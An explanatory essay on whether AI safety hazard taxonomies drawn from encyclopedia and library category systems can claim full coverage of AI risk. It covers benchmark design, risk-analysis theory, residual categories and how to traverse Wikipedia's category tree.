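# Can a hazard taxonomy built from encyclopedia categories cover all AI risk?

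## Hazard taxonomies, encyclopedia categories and the claim of full coverage

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves in ways that could hurt people. Chatbots are usually tested with a benchmark, which consists of a fixed set of prompts, a rule for judging the answers and a final score. Nobody can write prompts about everything, so a benchmark's builders start by listing the kinds of dangerous behaviour to test. This list, usually arranged in two or three levels from broad to narrow, is called a hazard taxonomy. Builders can ask experts for one, merge older lists, or go through the headings of an encyclopedia such as Wikipedia and consider what an AI system could do wrong under each. Encyclopedias are appealing because their editors set out to describe all of human knowledge, so it seems that every danger must fall under some heading.

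### Harm, hazard and risk

"Hazard", "harm" and "risk" are near synonyms in everyday speech, but safety engineers distinguish them. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) follows an international engineering standard in defining a hazard as a "source or situation with a potential for harm". Its example is a model giving unsafe advice. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether bleach and vinegar clean better together, and the chatbot replies that the mixture is safe. The reply is a hazard, and the harm is the injury to the user who mixes them and breathes in the chlorine gas. Risk is that injury taken together with its likelihood and severity.

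Vidgen and colleagues count only damage to people as harm. A wider definition that includes groups, institutions and the environment is more useful for a question about all AI risk.

The same hazard can carry very different risks in different systems. The bleach reply poses little risk in a program that lawyers use to search contracts, because hardly anyone will ask about bleach there, but it poses much more in an assistant for household chores. Nobody can judge the risk from the reply alone, so benchmark builders classify hazards and mostly leave it to whoever deploys the system to assess the risk.

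### From taxonomy to score

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes AILuminate, a benchmark that uses hazard categories to judge chatbot replies. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark's developers chose twelve categories, including violent crimes, privacy, hate and specialized advice, and wrote a rule for each that separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. The rule for specialized advice forbids a chatbot from telling a user that a dangerous activity is categorically safe, so the bleach reply breaks it.

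Three suppliers then wrote the test items, which are single prompts. The official set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category, and developers have another 12,000 to practise on. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who gives an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. The chatbot answers each prompt once. A group of language models marks whether each answer violates the rules, and people check a small share of the marks. The grading software then converts the marks into grades from Poor to Excellent, one for each hazard and one overall.

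If the taxonomy omits a hazard, a chatbot that fails on it every time gets the same grade as one that never does, for two reasons. First, nobody writes a prompt about the hazard. A chatbot can in principle give a dangerous answer to any prompt, but Vidgen and colleagues point out that it is much likelier to do so when the prompt invites one. Second, if a dangerous answer turns up anyway, the evaluator has no rule to mark it by. Ghosh and colleagues tell their human annotators to judge answers strictly by the written policy, whatever their own views. An answer may break the rule of a category other than its prompt's, but only if that category is one of the twelve.

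In 2024, MLCommons released a trial version of its AI safety benchmark with a taxonomy of 13 hazard categories and tests for seven of them. None of the 43,090 test items covered specialized advice, so a chatbot could have recommended mixing bleach and vinegar to everyone who asked without losing marks. Vidgen and colleagues wrote that the tests "inevitably do not comprehensively reflect all possible hazards" and asked people not to use the trial version to assess safety.

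Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk their makers looked for. Of these, 170 (81%) tested for risks defined beforehand, with fixed triggers. Another 33 searched for new variants of known risks, five drew on failures that machine-learning researchers had documented elsewhere, and only two could find risks nobody had foreseen. Only 72 of the 210 came with an account of their blind spots.

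Nor is the resulting grade a measure of risk. Most of the makers, 79% by the same review, report little more than a pass–fail rate. Yu and colleagues show with a small calculation how much that can hide. They take the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse harmful prompts, and multiply it by how often such prompts occur in real conversations:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

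For self-harm this gives (1 − 0.978) × 0.0005, or about one query in 100,000. For hate and toxicity it gives (1 − 0.951) × 0.0014, or about seven in 100,000. The estimated frequencies differ about sixfold, although the refusal rates are similar, at 98% and 95%. The calculation leaves out severity, the other component of risk.

### Where the encyclopedia comes in

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested whether chatbots become less safe when they can look up documents before answering. To produce test items, they found one or more Wikipedia categories for each subcategory of the AILuminate taxonomy and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that the articles in those categories answered. A heading or article used to produce test items is called a seed.

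The choice of source changed the taxonomy. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out privacy because they assumed that a public encyclopedia holds no private information, and intellectual property because Wikipedia forbids uploading copyrighted material without permission. They also left out requests to generate harmful content, because they were testing question answering, and specialized advice, which they considered poorly defined and too dependent on context. The resulting taxonomy no longer covers the bleach reply, which AILuminate had included.

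That project took its hazards from MLCommons and its questions from Wikipedia. A builder can go further and take the hazard categories from the encyclopedia's headings too. The arrangement of the headings then determines which hazards are tested at all, so the kind of arrangement matters.

### Category trees, shelf classifications and subject headings

Wikipedia introduced categories in May 2004, more than three years after its first articles. An editor puts an article into a category by adding a tag to its text, and can put one category inside another the same way. Voss (2006), in *Collaborative thesaurus tagging the Wikipedia way*, counted 91,502 categories and 923,196 articles in the English edition at the start of 2006. *Mining Meaning from Wikipedia* (2008) reported almost 400,000 categories.

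Wikipedia's category system is only loosely a tree, because a category can belong to several larger ones. The category Libraries, for example, was in four: Buildings and structures, Civil services, Culture, and Library and information science. A chain of categories can also lead back to its own start. *Mining Meaning from Wikipedia* describes such loops as rare, while *Need to Categorize* (Akdag Salah, Gao and colleagues, 2011) reports many. The network also has no fixed top. To get a tree they could study, Akdag Salah and colleagues had to choose a top, the page "Main topic classifications", and discard every link that did not follow the hierarchy below it. Anyone who collects hazards by going through Wikipedia's categories also chooses where to start and which links to follow, knowingly or not.

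A shelf classification is a tree because a printed book can stand in only one place. In the Dewey Decimal Classification, used by many libraries, every subject has a number and each further digit narrows it. Voss traces Earth's moon through both Dewey and Wikipedia's categories. In Dewey the only path runs from science (5) through earth sciences (55), other parts of the world (559) and extraterrestrial worlds (559.9) to the moon (559.91). Wikipedia has several paths, including one through astronomy, astronomical objects and moons.

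Subject headings are the standard terms under which a reader can look up a work in the catalogue, and a book with a single shelf number can have several of them. El-Hoshy (1998), in *Charting a Changing Language with LCSH*, describes how the Library of Congress adds a heading when it acquires works on a topic and its cataloguers see a need to name it. The Library added "Refrigerators" in 1908 and "Internet (Computer Network)" in 1992. Librarians use the term "literary warrant" for the principle that a heading needs existing publications on its topic.

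Wikipedia's categories resemble subject headings more than shelf numbers, because an article can belong to many of them. Voss concludes that they form a thesaurus in the librarian's sense, a set of terms linked to broader, narrower and related terms.

### How far library evidence carries over

Librarians have long examined their own headings, and researchers have documented biases in them. Wikipedia's categories have had less scrutiny. Suchecki, Akdag Salah and colleagues remarked in *Evolution of Wikipedia's Category Structure* (2012) that the categories had attracted relatively little attention. The work on library headings is a reasonable guide to them, because in both systems people arrange published knowledge under agreed names. The hierarchies are also similar in depth. Voss found that a Dewey class lies 5.7 levels down on average and a Wikipedia category 5.4.

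Classifications of similar depth can still differ in content. Akdag Salah and colleagues compared the subjects of Wikipedia's 43 top categories with the nine main tables of the Universal Decimal Classification (UDC), a system common in European libraries. Most of the 43 fitted under one of the nine. Health and Environment were among the categories without a direct equivalent, which matters here because a person looking for hazards would probably check those two early.

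The analogy is weaker when it comes to who does the work. Professional cataloguers create Library of Congress headings. In 1983, before creating the heading "Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome", they had someone telephone the Centers for Disease Control to confirm that researchers had agreed on the name. According to Suchecki and colleagues, Wikipedia's volunteers started with no keyword list or framework, and nobody checked the links they made between categories. Anyone may change the category system, but *Tagging, Folksonomy & Co* reports that few Wikipedia authors do, so the habits of a small group could affect the whole system.

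Library headings and Wikipedia categories are also revised differently. A library weighs the benefit of a better heading against the work of correcting its catalogue. According to El-Hoshy, the Library of Congress kept "Aeroplanes" until the 1970s, and when it gave up "Moving-pictures" in 1987 it had to revise about 400 related records and thousands of catalogue entries. A Wikipedia editor can move an article to another category in a minute, although in 2006 renaming a category still left the old tag on every article in it. Suchecki and colleagues followed Wikipedia's category system month by month from 2004 to 2008 and found it mostly stable, with occasional reorganizations. A bias that lasted for decades in library headings may therefore have been removed from Wikipedia long ago, or never have been there, so the library studies are best treated as a list of things to check for.

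In *UDC in Action* (2013), some of the researchers who had compared Wikipedia with the UDC admitted that they had partly been comparing unlike things. Wikipedia's categories grew around a collection of articles, while the UDC's master file is a designed scheme that isn't attached to any collection of books. The number of Wikipedia categories on a subject therefore partly reflects how much volunteers have written about it. Akdag Salah and colleagues counted 86,133 Wikipedia category pages for the arts in the broad sense, including entertainment, compared with 68,546 entries in the entire UDC.

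### Coverage and balance

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) write in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that BELLS, a benchmark for the filters that screen users' requests to chatbots, "covers every harm type discussed in the literature" with its eleven categories. Vidgen and colleagues are much more cautious and say plainly that their taxonomy does not cover all possible hazard categories. The BELLS claim is still narrower than a claim to cover all AI risk, since it leaves out harms that no one has discussed yet.

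"The literature" serves here as the reference list, the set of hazards against which coverage is measured. Coverage is the share of that list that a taxonomy or test set includes, so a percentage is meaningless until the list is specified. The 2024 MLCommons trial had tests for seven of the 13 categories in its own taxonomy, or 54%, but for 100% of the categories its makers had declared in scope. Nobody knows what share it covered of all the hazards that AI systems pose. Calling a set of categories exhaustive is a stronger claim still, because it means that every possible case fits into a category.

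A taxonomy can include every hazard and still lead to a poor test, because the test items may be concentrated in a few categories. Balance is how the items are spread across categories, judged against a stated weighting. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts per category, but its single category for specialized advice covers election, financial, health and legal advice. If those four topics share the prompts equally, health advice gets 250, while defamation gets 1,000. Whether 250 is too few depends on how one weighs a wrong dose of medicine against a false statement about a living person. The imbalance could be far larger with an encyclopedia as the source. A builder who had drawn seeds in proportion to Wikipedia's category pages in 2008 would have taken a great many of them from the arts and entertainment.

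## What a claim of full coverage would have to mean

Calling a hazard taxonomy complete can mean that it has a place for every hazard or that it names every hazard. A category called "other" is enough to achieve the first. Testers need the second, because they cannot write prompts about a hazard that nobody has named. The argument for starting from an encyclopedia is that every danger must fall under some heading, which supports only the claim that the taxonomy has a place for every hazard.

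### Logical division

Logicians call splitting a class into smaller ones logical division. Its traditional rules are that each division should follow a single principle, the resulting classes should not overlap, and every member of the original class should fall into one of them.

Suppose someone divides AI harms by victim into harms to the user, harms to other people but not the user, and harms only to institutions or the environment. This division obeys all three rules. Anyone can check that it leaves nothing out, because the definition of harm used here allows no other victims.

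Practical taxonomies rarely look like that. Vidgen and colleagues define violent crimes by the act, indiscriminate weapons by the means, and child sexual exploitation partly by the victim's age. Rape is both violent and sexual, so it would fit two categories. They wrote rules for border cases to keep the categories from overlapping. Sexual violence counts as a sex-related crime, and violence against oneself counts as self-harm. Helping someone build a nerve-gas bomb comes under indiscriminate weapons, but encouraging its use comes under violent crimes.

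Rules like these settle overlaps but do nothing about gaps. When a taxonomy mixes several principles, nobody can check it for gaps by going through the possible values of one of them. Gaps are the more serious fault in a safety test because testers never test a hazard that falls into one, while an overlap may only waste some prompts on testing the same hazard twice.

### Why A and not-A exhaust everything

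The simplest way to rule out gaps is to divide a class into A and not-A. For example, every chatbot reply either gives dangerous medical advice or does not. This is true by logic alone, so we learn nothing from it about what the second group contains. That group includes poems about autumn, instructions for making nerve gas, and dangerous replies of kinds nobody has imagined yet.

One can go on dividing the remainder by taking out a second hazard, then a third. After n steps the classes are

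A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, and everything that is none of these.

A taxonomy with an "other" category is exhaustive no matter how many hazards it names. One that names a single hazard is as exhaustive as one that names a thousand, so exhaustiveness of this kind is not a measure of quality.

An encyclopedia's broadest headings have much the same effect as an "other" category. Health is one of Wikipedia's top categories, and a chatbot that talks a lonely user out of seeing friends surely belongs under it. But a builder who sees "Health" may think only of wrong doses and miracle cures, and so write no test item for loneliness even though the taxonomy covers it.

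### Risk as a set of scenarios

Nuclear engineers faced this problem decades before AI safety testers did. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government report, estimated how often reactor accidents would kill a given number of people, and critics objected that its list of accidents could not be complete. The best-known reply is Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981).

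A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. The risk is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

In the bleach example, the scenario is the mixing and the damage is the injury. Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as the set of scenarios and their damage, without the probabilities, which is close to what a taxonomy builder collects. They reject the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can give the same value to a rare disaster and a frequent small mishap.

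The set of scenarios has to be complete because analysts sort it by damage and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario, to get the probability of at least a given amount of damage. Suppose three accidents would kill 1, 10 and 100 people, with yearly probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The yearly probability of an accident that kills ten or more people is then 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011. If the analyst has overlooked a fourth accident, which would kill 50 people and has a probability of 0.002, the true figure is 0.0031, almost three times as high. A missing scenario can only make the risk look smaller. If scenarios overlap, the analyst counts the same event twice and the risk looks larger, which is why Kaplan and Garrick ask for categories that exclude one another.

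Kaplan and Garrick answer a critic who argues that the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the danger lies in what the analysts did not think of. They accept this point about analysis but reject the critic's conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because whatever is built instead will also need a risk analysis, and that analysis will be incomplete too. The reply is fair, but it shows only that every option has a blind spot. Some blind spots may be larger than others, and one would expect a new technology to have a larger one than an old technology.

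Kaplan and Garrick then make the list complete by adding a category. Each scenario on it is already a category, since "pipe break" includes breaks of many kinds and sizes. An analyst can therefore add one more, numbered N+1, to hold every scenario not on the list. With this residual class the set is "logically complete". Kaplan and Garrick acknowledge that this looks like "a logical trick", but defend it because it replaces an emotional question about the unknown with a numerical one. The analyst has to say what probability the residual class deserves and on what evidence.

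One piece of evidence is always to hand. No scenario in the residual class has happened yet, or the analysts would have put it on the list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, converts that fact into a number. If unlisted accidents strike at random with a steady frequency φ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT), so

revised belief in φ ∝ earlier belief in φ × e^(−φT).

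An analyst might start by giving equal probability to two frequencies of unlisted accidents, one every 10 years and one every 1,000 years. The probability of 50 years without such an accident is e^(−5) ≈ 0.007 at the higher frequency and e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.95 at the lower. After 50 years without one, the probability the analyst gives to the higher frequency should therefore drop from 50% to about 0.7%.

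The calculation is sound but limited. A triplet also needs a consequence, and 50 years without an unlisted accident do not show how bad the first one would be. The result also depends on T being experience with similar equipment. Reactors run for decades, but developers replace a chatbot within months and give the next one new abilities. Finally, the result depends on people recognizing an unlisted event when it happens, and somebody who follows a chatbot's bad advice at home may never report it.

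In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) put a small "c" for "complete" after the set of triplets, and explained that analysts want all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". Even the weaker requirement is hard to satisfy, because an analyst can call a scenario unimportant only after thinking of it and estimating its likelihood and damage.

Adding a residual class has not ended the objection that risk analyses are incomplete. Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, named incompleteness as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out above all others, even in nuclear power, the field that has used it longest. He says much of this incompleteness is a choice. Analysts know how to include several reactors failing together, sabotage or a cut-off site, but leave them out because regulations don't require them.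 He traces the loss of cooling at Fukushima's Unit 1 in 2011 to an incomplete understanding of how the safety valves behaved under degraded conditions. A residual class does not fix such omissions, and it may even make analysts more comfortable with them.

### What ends up in "other"

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied classifications used in hospitals, government offices and laboratories. They describe an ideal system much as the logicians' rules do. It applies consistent principles, its categories exclude one another, and it covers everything within its scope. No working system they examined met these requirements, and they doubted that any could.

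Their main case is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's scheme for recording illnesses and causes of death. It classifies by at least four principles, and the phrase "not elsewhere classified" appears throughout it, but never at the top level. The designers spread these residual classes out so that uncertainty would stay local and not ruin the figures for any one disease or place. A hazard taxonomy can use the same device. A tester who reads "other privacy violations" knows at least to look for ways of exposing personal information, while a single "other" at the top gives no direction.

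Official lists of occupations work similarly. The Australian and New Zealand classification has 77 residual classes, each attached to a group of related jobs. An occupation that few people hold goes into one of these classes instead of getting its own entry. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, points out that this rule makes "Prime Minister" residual, and that a similar rule for diseases would make rare cases of bubonic plague residual too. The rule would be bad for safety testing because some of the hazards that matter most are rare and severe.

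A residual class also mixes things that have little in common. People tick "none of the above" because their case is new, because it is shameful, or because no word for it exists, and Star notes that nobody can sort these answers afterwards without going back to investigate. People rarely investigate, because they use the residual class so that they can concentrate on their main problem.

Her example of the harm is the early years of AIDS. Health officials associated the disease with gay men, and for several years the cases that did not fit, such as those of people who had received blood transfusions, remained "not elsewhere categorized". The argument from Bayes' theorem assumes that analysts add a scenario to the list once it has occurred, but this one occurred repeatedly and stayed in the residual class.

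### Complete for a purpose

Many theorists of classification would call the search for a complete scheme mistaken, because people always classify for a purpose and different purposes call for different classes. The reference entry *Classification system (Library science)*, which discusses Miksa's 1998 criticism of the librarian S. R. Ranganathan, lists the belief in one best subject classification for all purposes among the field's problems. The ICD fits this view. Its full title is the *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems*, and Bowker and Star explain that it includes only statistically significant diseases and does not try to classify all disease.

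Too much detail can also defeat a scheme's purpose. A 1927 manual on deaths with several simultaneous causes listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations. Full instructions for filling in the death certificate would have taken 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Doctors already found filling in certificates boring, and later checks showed that they favoured certain categories.

A claim of completeness can still be meaningful. Bowker and Star ask even the ideal system to cover only what lies within its scope, and a scheme with a narrow scope can sometimes do that. For example, the makers of a chatbot that can only book, move and cancel hospital appointments could list those three actions and check each for the wrong patient, clinic and time. That list would be complete for checking whether the chatbot makes the bookings that patients ask for, but it would not cover every harm,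 since a correct booking could still reveal an illness to a relative who reads the confirmation.

So a classification can serve a purpose and still be expected to be complete, provided that its builder states the purpose and the scope. A claim to cover "all AI risk" removes the limits that made the appointment list possible. An encyclopedia's headings do not restore those limits, because editors created the headings to help readers find articles.

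### A taxonomy with 996 labels

In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) present a family of small models that screen prompts and chatbot replies for harmful content. They trained the models on a taxonomy of 996 labels, compared with the 12 or 13 categories of the MLCommons benchmarks. The 996 labels consist of 16 broad categories, 126 subcategories and 854 bottom-level labels. The broad category "safe and benign" has 24 bottom-level labels for harmless text on sensitive subjects, and "other or uncertain" has 12. The remaining 14 broad categories share 818 bottom-level labels, 177 of which belong to biological, medical and environmental harm.

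The "Other or uncertain" category makes the taxonomy formally complete, since it can hold whatever the other categories miss. But Stepanov and Smechov describe its contents as uncertain boundary cases, meaning texts that are hard to place. A hazard that nobody has foreseen would go into the same category, though it is different from a text that is hard to place.

A tester can do little with a residual class, as the method used to produce training examples shows. A language model wrote 30 unsafe prompts for each label. The residual branch has 15 labels, counting all three levels, so this method would yield 450 prompts for it, but it is hard to say what they should be about. A prompt about one of the 14 named categories belongs in a different branch. If a prompt is about some other hazard, someone has now thought of that hazard and can give it its own label. A prompt that is merely ambiguous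 tests how the filter handles ambiguity. None of these prompts sample the hazards that nobody has thought of.

Even a formally complete taxonomy does not guarantee that a new hazard gets a label. The models score each label separately and output only the labels that score above a threshold, normally 0.5. A text about an unfamiliar danger could score below the threshold on every label, including "other or uncertain", because the models learned that label from particular examples too.

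Stepanov and Smechov do not claim that their taxonomy covers all risk. They plan to keep updating it as new threats from AI agents emerge. By the formal standard, they would not need to update it, because any new threat already has a place in it.

### Four claims of rising strength

The sentence "this taxonomy covers all AI risk" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

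The weakest claim of full coverage is that the taxonomy covers every heading in its source. To support it, a builder needs a dated copy of the category system, a record of where the search started and which links it followed, and a written decision about which hazard, if any, each heading suggests. A second person can then repeat a sample of these decisions to see whether the judgements agree. Even if the claim holds, the taxonomy may still miss hazards that have no heading.

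The next possible claim is that the taxonomy covers every hazard in a named reference list. The evidence is a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. Vidgen and colleagues published a side-by-side comparison of their categories with 17 other taxonomies and concluded that theirs were similar to what others had released. Coverage is a stronger claim than similarity, so the builder has to name the edition of the list, have two people do the matching separately, and report anything left unmatched. Broad categories make matching too easy, since "Health" matches almost any injury, so it is fair to demand at least one test item for each hazard on the list.

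A claim to cover every hazard now known is much harder to support, because no list of all known hazards exists. The claim made for BELLS comes close to this. The best available evidence would be that a wide search had stopped finding new hazards, after covering other taxonomies, records of real incidents, research in several languages, and interviews with people who deal with the injuries. Vidgen and colleagues reviewed more than 25 taxonomies and over 50 research and policy papers, interviewed 12 experts from civil society, and still disclaimed full coverage. Statistical methods can estimate how many classes of hazard a search has missed, under assumptions that need checking. Even a wide search could miss a failure that a company knows about but has not published. A careful builder would therefore claim only to have found no further hazards in the sources searched up to a given date.

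The strongest claim is that the taxonomy covers every possible hazard. An "other" category makes this true by definition but doesn't help a tester. If the claim is that the taxonomy names every possible hazard, no search could prove it, and one unlisted hazard would refute it. Dividing hazards by a single principle, such as the earlier division by victim, is more useful than adding an "other" category because a tester can use each class to decide where to look. Combining several such divisions, which librarians call facets, makes the classes smaller, but someone still has to think of the hazards that belong in each. The claim is realistic only for a system like the appointment chatbot, whose makers can list every action it can take and have said in advance which outcomes count as harm.

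## Building a hazard taxonomy from a category tree, step by step

The main practical advantage of starting from an encyclopedia is breadth, although no category tree can show that a taxonomy names every hazard. People who list hazards from memory think first of the dangers they work on or read about. Going through an encyclopedia also makes them consider subjects such as farming, music and inheritance law. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific misuse with academic disciplines as its top headings, covers twelve disciplines, including law, economics, and agricultural and food science. The five earlier benchmarks it is compared with each covered between three and seven. More disciplines do not guarantee more hazards, but including food science did require the benchmark's makers to write questions about it.

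The source is also public. Wikipedia releases dated copies of its whole database, so a second team can start from the same headings and follow the same links, which isn't possible with a brainstorming session. Collecting headings with a program costs almost nothing, whereas Meta had 350 experts from various professions write attacks on its LLaMA-2 chat models over several months, according to the survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024).

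Each heading also comes with articles, which give the writer of a test item facts to work with and the person who checks it a passage to compare with the chatbot's answer. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) shows the benefit using textbooks and official guidance instead of an encyclopedia. It required at least one question for every key point in those texts, so a reviewer can look for skipped points.

Searches of research preprints found no evaluation that takes its hazards purely from a category tree, though one may exist outside the research literature. The closest is HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions described in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment* (2023). Its makers repeatedly asked ChatGPT for topics and got ten broad ones, such as "Mathematics and Logic", with ten subtopics each. The list looks like an encyclopedia's table of contents, but because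 ChatGPT generated it, there is no dated source to check it against. *StealthGraph* (2026) draws its seeds from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, but its makers picked the root headings for each domain themselves.

Different projects have tried the steps separately, so a builder has to combine them into one procedure. The steps are choosing a source and root headings, following the links to a set depth, removing loops and duplicates, deciding which headings suggest hazards, merging those headings, and writing the test items.

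### Choosing the source and the root headings

Wikipedia's categorization guideline, which its editors are supposed to follow, names a single top-level category, Contents. In a copy of Wikipedia from January 2008, Suchecki and colleagues found categories for Wikipedia's administration, its portals and its own editors directly below Contents. The guideline calls categories that serve editors "administrative" and those that help readers find articles "content" categories. Only content categories are useful for a hazard taxonomy, so the builder has to start lower in the tree.

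Reading every category is not realistic. Wikipedia had more than 1.4 million categories in July 2020, according to *Learning optimal Bayesian prior probabilities from data* (2021). At one minute each, one person would need about twelve years of full-time work to read them. The builder must start from a few narrower categories or have a program do most of the reading.

Starting from a narrow root category also causes problems. *World Literature According to Wikipedia* (2017) needed a list of writers and tried the category Writers as its root, which brought in even more people who were not writers. Other roots also failed to produce a suitable set, as did filters such as keeping only categories with "writer" in the name. Deciding whether a heading belongs to "dangers to health" is much harder than the fairly easy question of whether somebody is a writer.

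The category tree also depends on the language edition. *Tailoring and Evaluating the Wikipedia for in-Domain Comparable Corpora Extraction* (España-Bonet, Barrón-Cedeño and Màrquez, 2020) compared ten editions. The English edition had 1,206,065 categories, but only 2,081 existed in all ten, and the smaller editions were generally not subsets of the larger ones.

The *Encyclopedia of World Problems and Human Potential* needs much less sifting because its entries are already problems. The Union of International Associations (UIA), which collects data on international organizations, began the project in 1972 with a foundation called Mankind 2000 and published the first edition in 1976. According to UIA's *About the Encyclopedia*, the first entries came from UIA's directory of international organizations, because these organizations generally exist to confront some problem. UIA now lists more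 than 56,000 problems.

Under the editors' rules, archived in UIA's *Encyclopedia of World Problems*, a problem should exist in at least three countries, be recognized by more than one expert, and be documented in serious publications. A problem that does not exist yet can also qualify if someone predicts it and calls for prevention now, which is useful for AI because some of the feared harms have not happened. Less helpfully, the editors exclude problems internal to one discipline, and UIA also leaves out most problems of protecting existing institutions, unless those institutions protect human rights or something similar. A taxonomy that counts damage to institutions as harm would need another source for it.

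The arrangement is again a network, since a problem can have several broader problems above it. UIA records that an earlier edition had 13,167 problems and 80,394 cross-references, or about six per problem. In its five main sections, 308 problems stood at the top of a hierarchy, few enough for a small team to read in a day. Some cross-references show that one problem aggravates another. A builder could follow these from something a chatbot might do, such as spreading a false rumour, to the larger harms it might aggravate. *Loop Mining in the Encyclopedia of World Problems* (Vacilando, 2015) reports that chains of aggravation occasionally return to their starting point. These loops are worth keeping because they describe problems that make each other worse.

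The encyclopedia's entries describe conditions in society, so the builder still has to work out how an AI system could cause or worsen each one. Some entries contain only a name and cross-references, which leaves no text to base a test item on. UIA itself calls the encyclopedia "perpetually incomplete".

Builders who want even less sifting can use safety standards or regulations. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household dangers for AI agents and robots, takes most of its hazards from safety standards, including a British housing rating system with 21 hazard profiles, and adds property damage from home-insurance surveys. *SoSBench* (2025) bases 3,000 prompts in six scientific fields on terms that regulations class as hazardous. Using these sources saves work because someone has already decided what is dangerous, but the builder won't find dangers that no regulator has written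 down.

### How Wikipedia's categories connect

Under the guideline, an editor should put one category inside another only if its members, with perhaps a few exceptions, also belong to the larger one. A category may have several parents, but chains of categories should never form a closed loop. If editors always kept to these rules, the categories would be safe to follow to any depth, and everything below a heading for poisons would be a poison.

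Not every link in the guideline's own example of a chain means "is a kind of". The chain runs from Cities in France to Populated places in France to Geography of France. A city is a populated place, but it is not a geography. The last link goes from a set category, which holds examples of a class, to a topic category, which holds anything about a subject. Both kinds of category are legitimate, but nothing in a link shows whether it leads to a broader class or to a topic.

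Thornton (2011), in *Contentious Categories*, analysed the discussions on one Wikipedia page from June 2004 to January 2005, just after the category system began. One editor asked for a way to distinguish categories whose members are all examples of the thing the category names from categories that only link related pages for convenience. The editors never took up the problem of mixing the two, and by 2011 Thornton found that most links between larger and smaller categories expressed only an association. *Structuring Wikipedia Articles with Section Recommendations* (2018) gives the example of the category Stanford University. No member can be "a Stanford University", so editors use the category to label anything connected with the university, which the guideline tells them not to do.

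Following several category links in a row can lead to an unrelated topic, because association does not carry over from one link to the next. In 2008 the category Pork contained Domestic Pig, Bacon Bits, Full Breakfast, and Religious Restrictions on the Consumption of Pork, according to *Mining Meaning from Wikipedia*. Each makes sense to someone browsing, but a taxonomy builder who starts at Pork looking for food hazards could soon be reading about farm buildings by way of Domestic Pig, or about tea by way of Full Breakfast.

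Categories that stray from the original topic are sometimes useful. For example, the heading on religious restrictions could lead a team to consider a chatbot wrongly assuring an observant Muslim or Jewish user that a dish contains no pork. A team thinking about undercooked meat would probably miss this hazard. This kind of drift provides some of the breadth that makes the method attractive.

España-Bonet and her co-authors trace a longer path in the English edition of May 2020:

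Space → Geometry → Geometric measurement → Dimension → Space

Someone who starts at Space to look for the dangers of spaceflight reaches geometry after one link and returns to Space after four. A program that doesn't record which categories it has visited would loop forever. The category Language also leads to Geometric measurement after seven links, and the path has already reached physics by the sixth. A program that accepts every link without checking it would count everything below Geometric measurement as part of language.

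A simple model shows how quickly small errors build up. Suppose a fraction r of links stay on topic and a path that leaves the topic never comes back. The share of paths still on topic after d links is then

share on topic = r^d.

If four in five links stay on topic, the share of paths still on topic is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 after five links and 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 after seven. Some real paths leave the topic and later return, which this calculation doesn't count. In the German edition, España-Bonet and colleagues found that the share of categories related to astronomy rose again at the twelfth level below the root.

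Wikipedia's software doesn't stop editors from creating category loops. An old version of its categorization guideline mentions a loop of 22 categories that somebody found and removed in January 2006. *Wikipedia Arborification and Stratified Explicit Semantic Analysis* (2012) describes following category links from 2,782,242 pages of the French edition. Of these paths, 2,162,115 ended in one of the same 50 loops, most of which were pairs of categories that contained each other, such as Zoologie and Animal. A network can therefore have very few loops even when most paths end in one, which may explain why researchers disagree about how common loops are.

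### Setting the depth

Depth is the number of levels a program goes down from the root before it stops. *WikiDoMiner* (2022), a tool that collects articles on a subject, starts at depth 0 with only the articles that match a keyword, usually a few hundred. Depth 1 adds every other article in the same categories, depth 2 adds those in the subcategories, and so on. The layers grow fast. The category Rail transport, for instance, has 31 subcategories.

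Many projects choose a depth that seems reasonable. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) stopped at four levels for art, biology and sports and at five for subjects such as chemistry and philosophy, because pages became less relevant at deeper levels. Each subject still had between 31,132 and 55,121 articles.

España-Bonet and colleagues use a program to choose how many levels of the tree to keep. It collects the most frequent words in the articles directly under the root, then goes down one level at a time and counts the category titles that contain at least one of those words. The program stops when the share of such titles falls below a threshold. In their illustration, the share is two out of two on the first level, two out of three on the second, three out of five on the third and four out of nine on the fourth. With a threshold of 50%, the program keeps three levels and discards the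 fourth.

The results depend heavily on the settings. Starting from Archaeology, in an English edition of 4,514,317 articles, three versions of the rule gave these results:

| Words used | Share of titles required | Levels kept | Articles collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most frequent | 60% | 5 | 65,343 |
| 100 most frequent | 50% | 6 | 236,951 |
| Most frequent tenth of all words | 50% | 16 | 4,442,585 |

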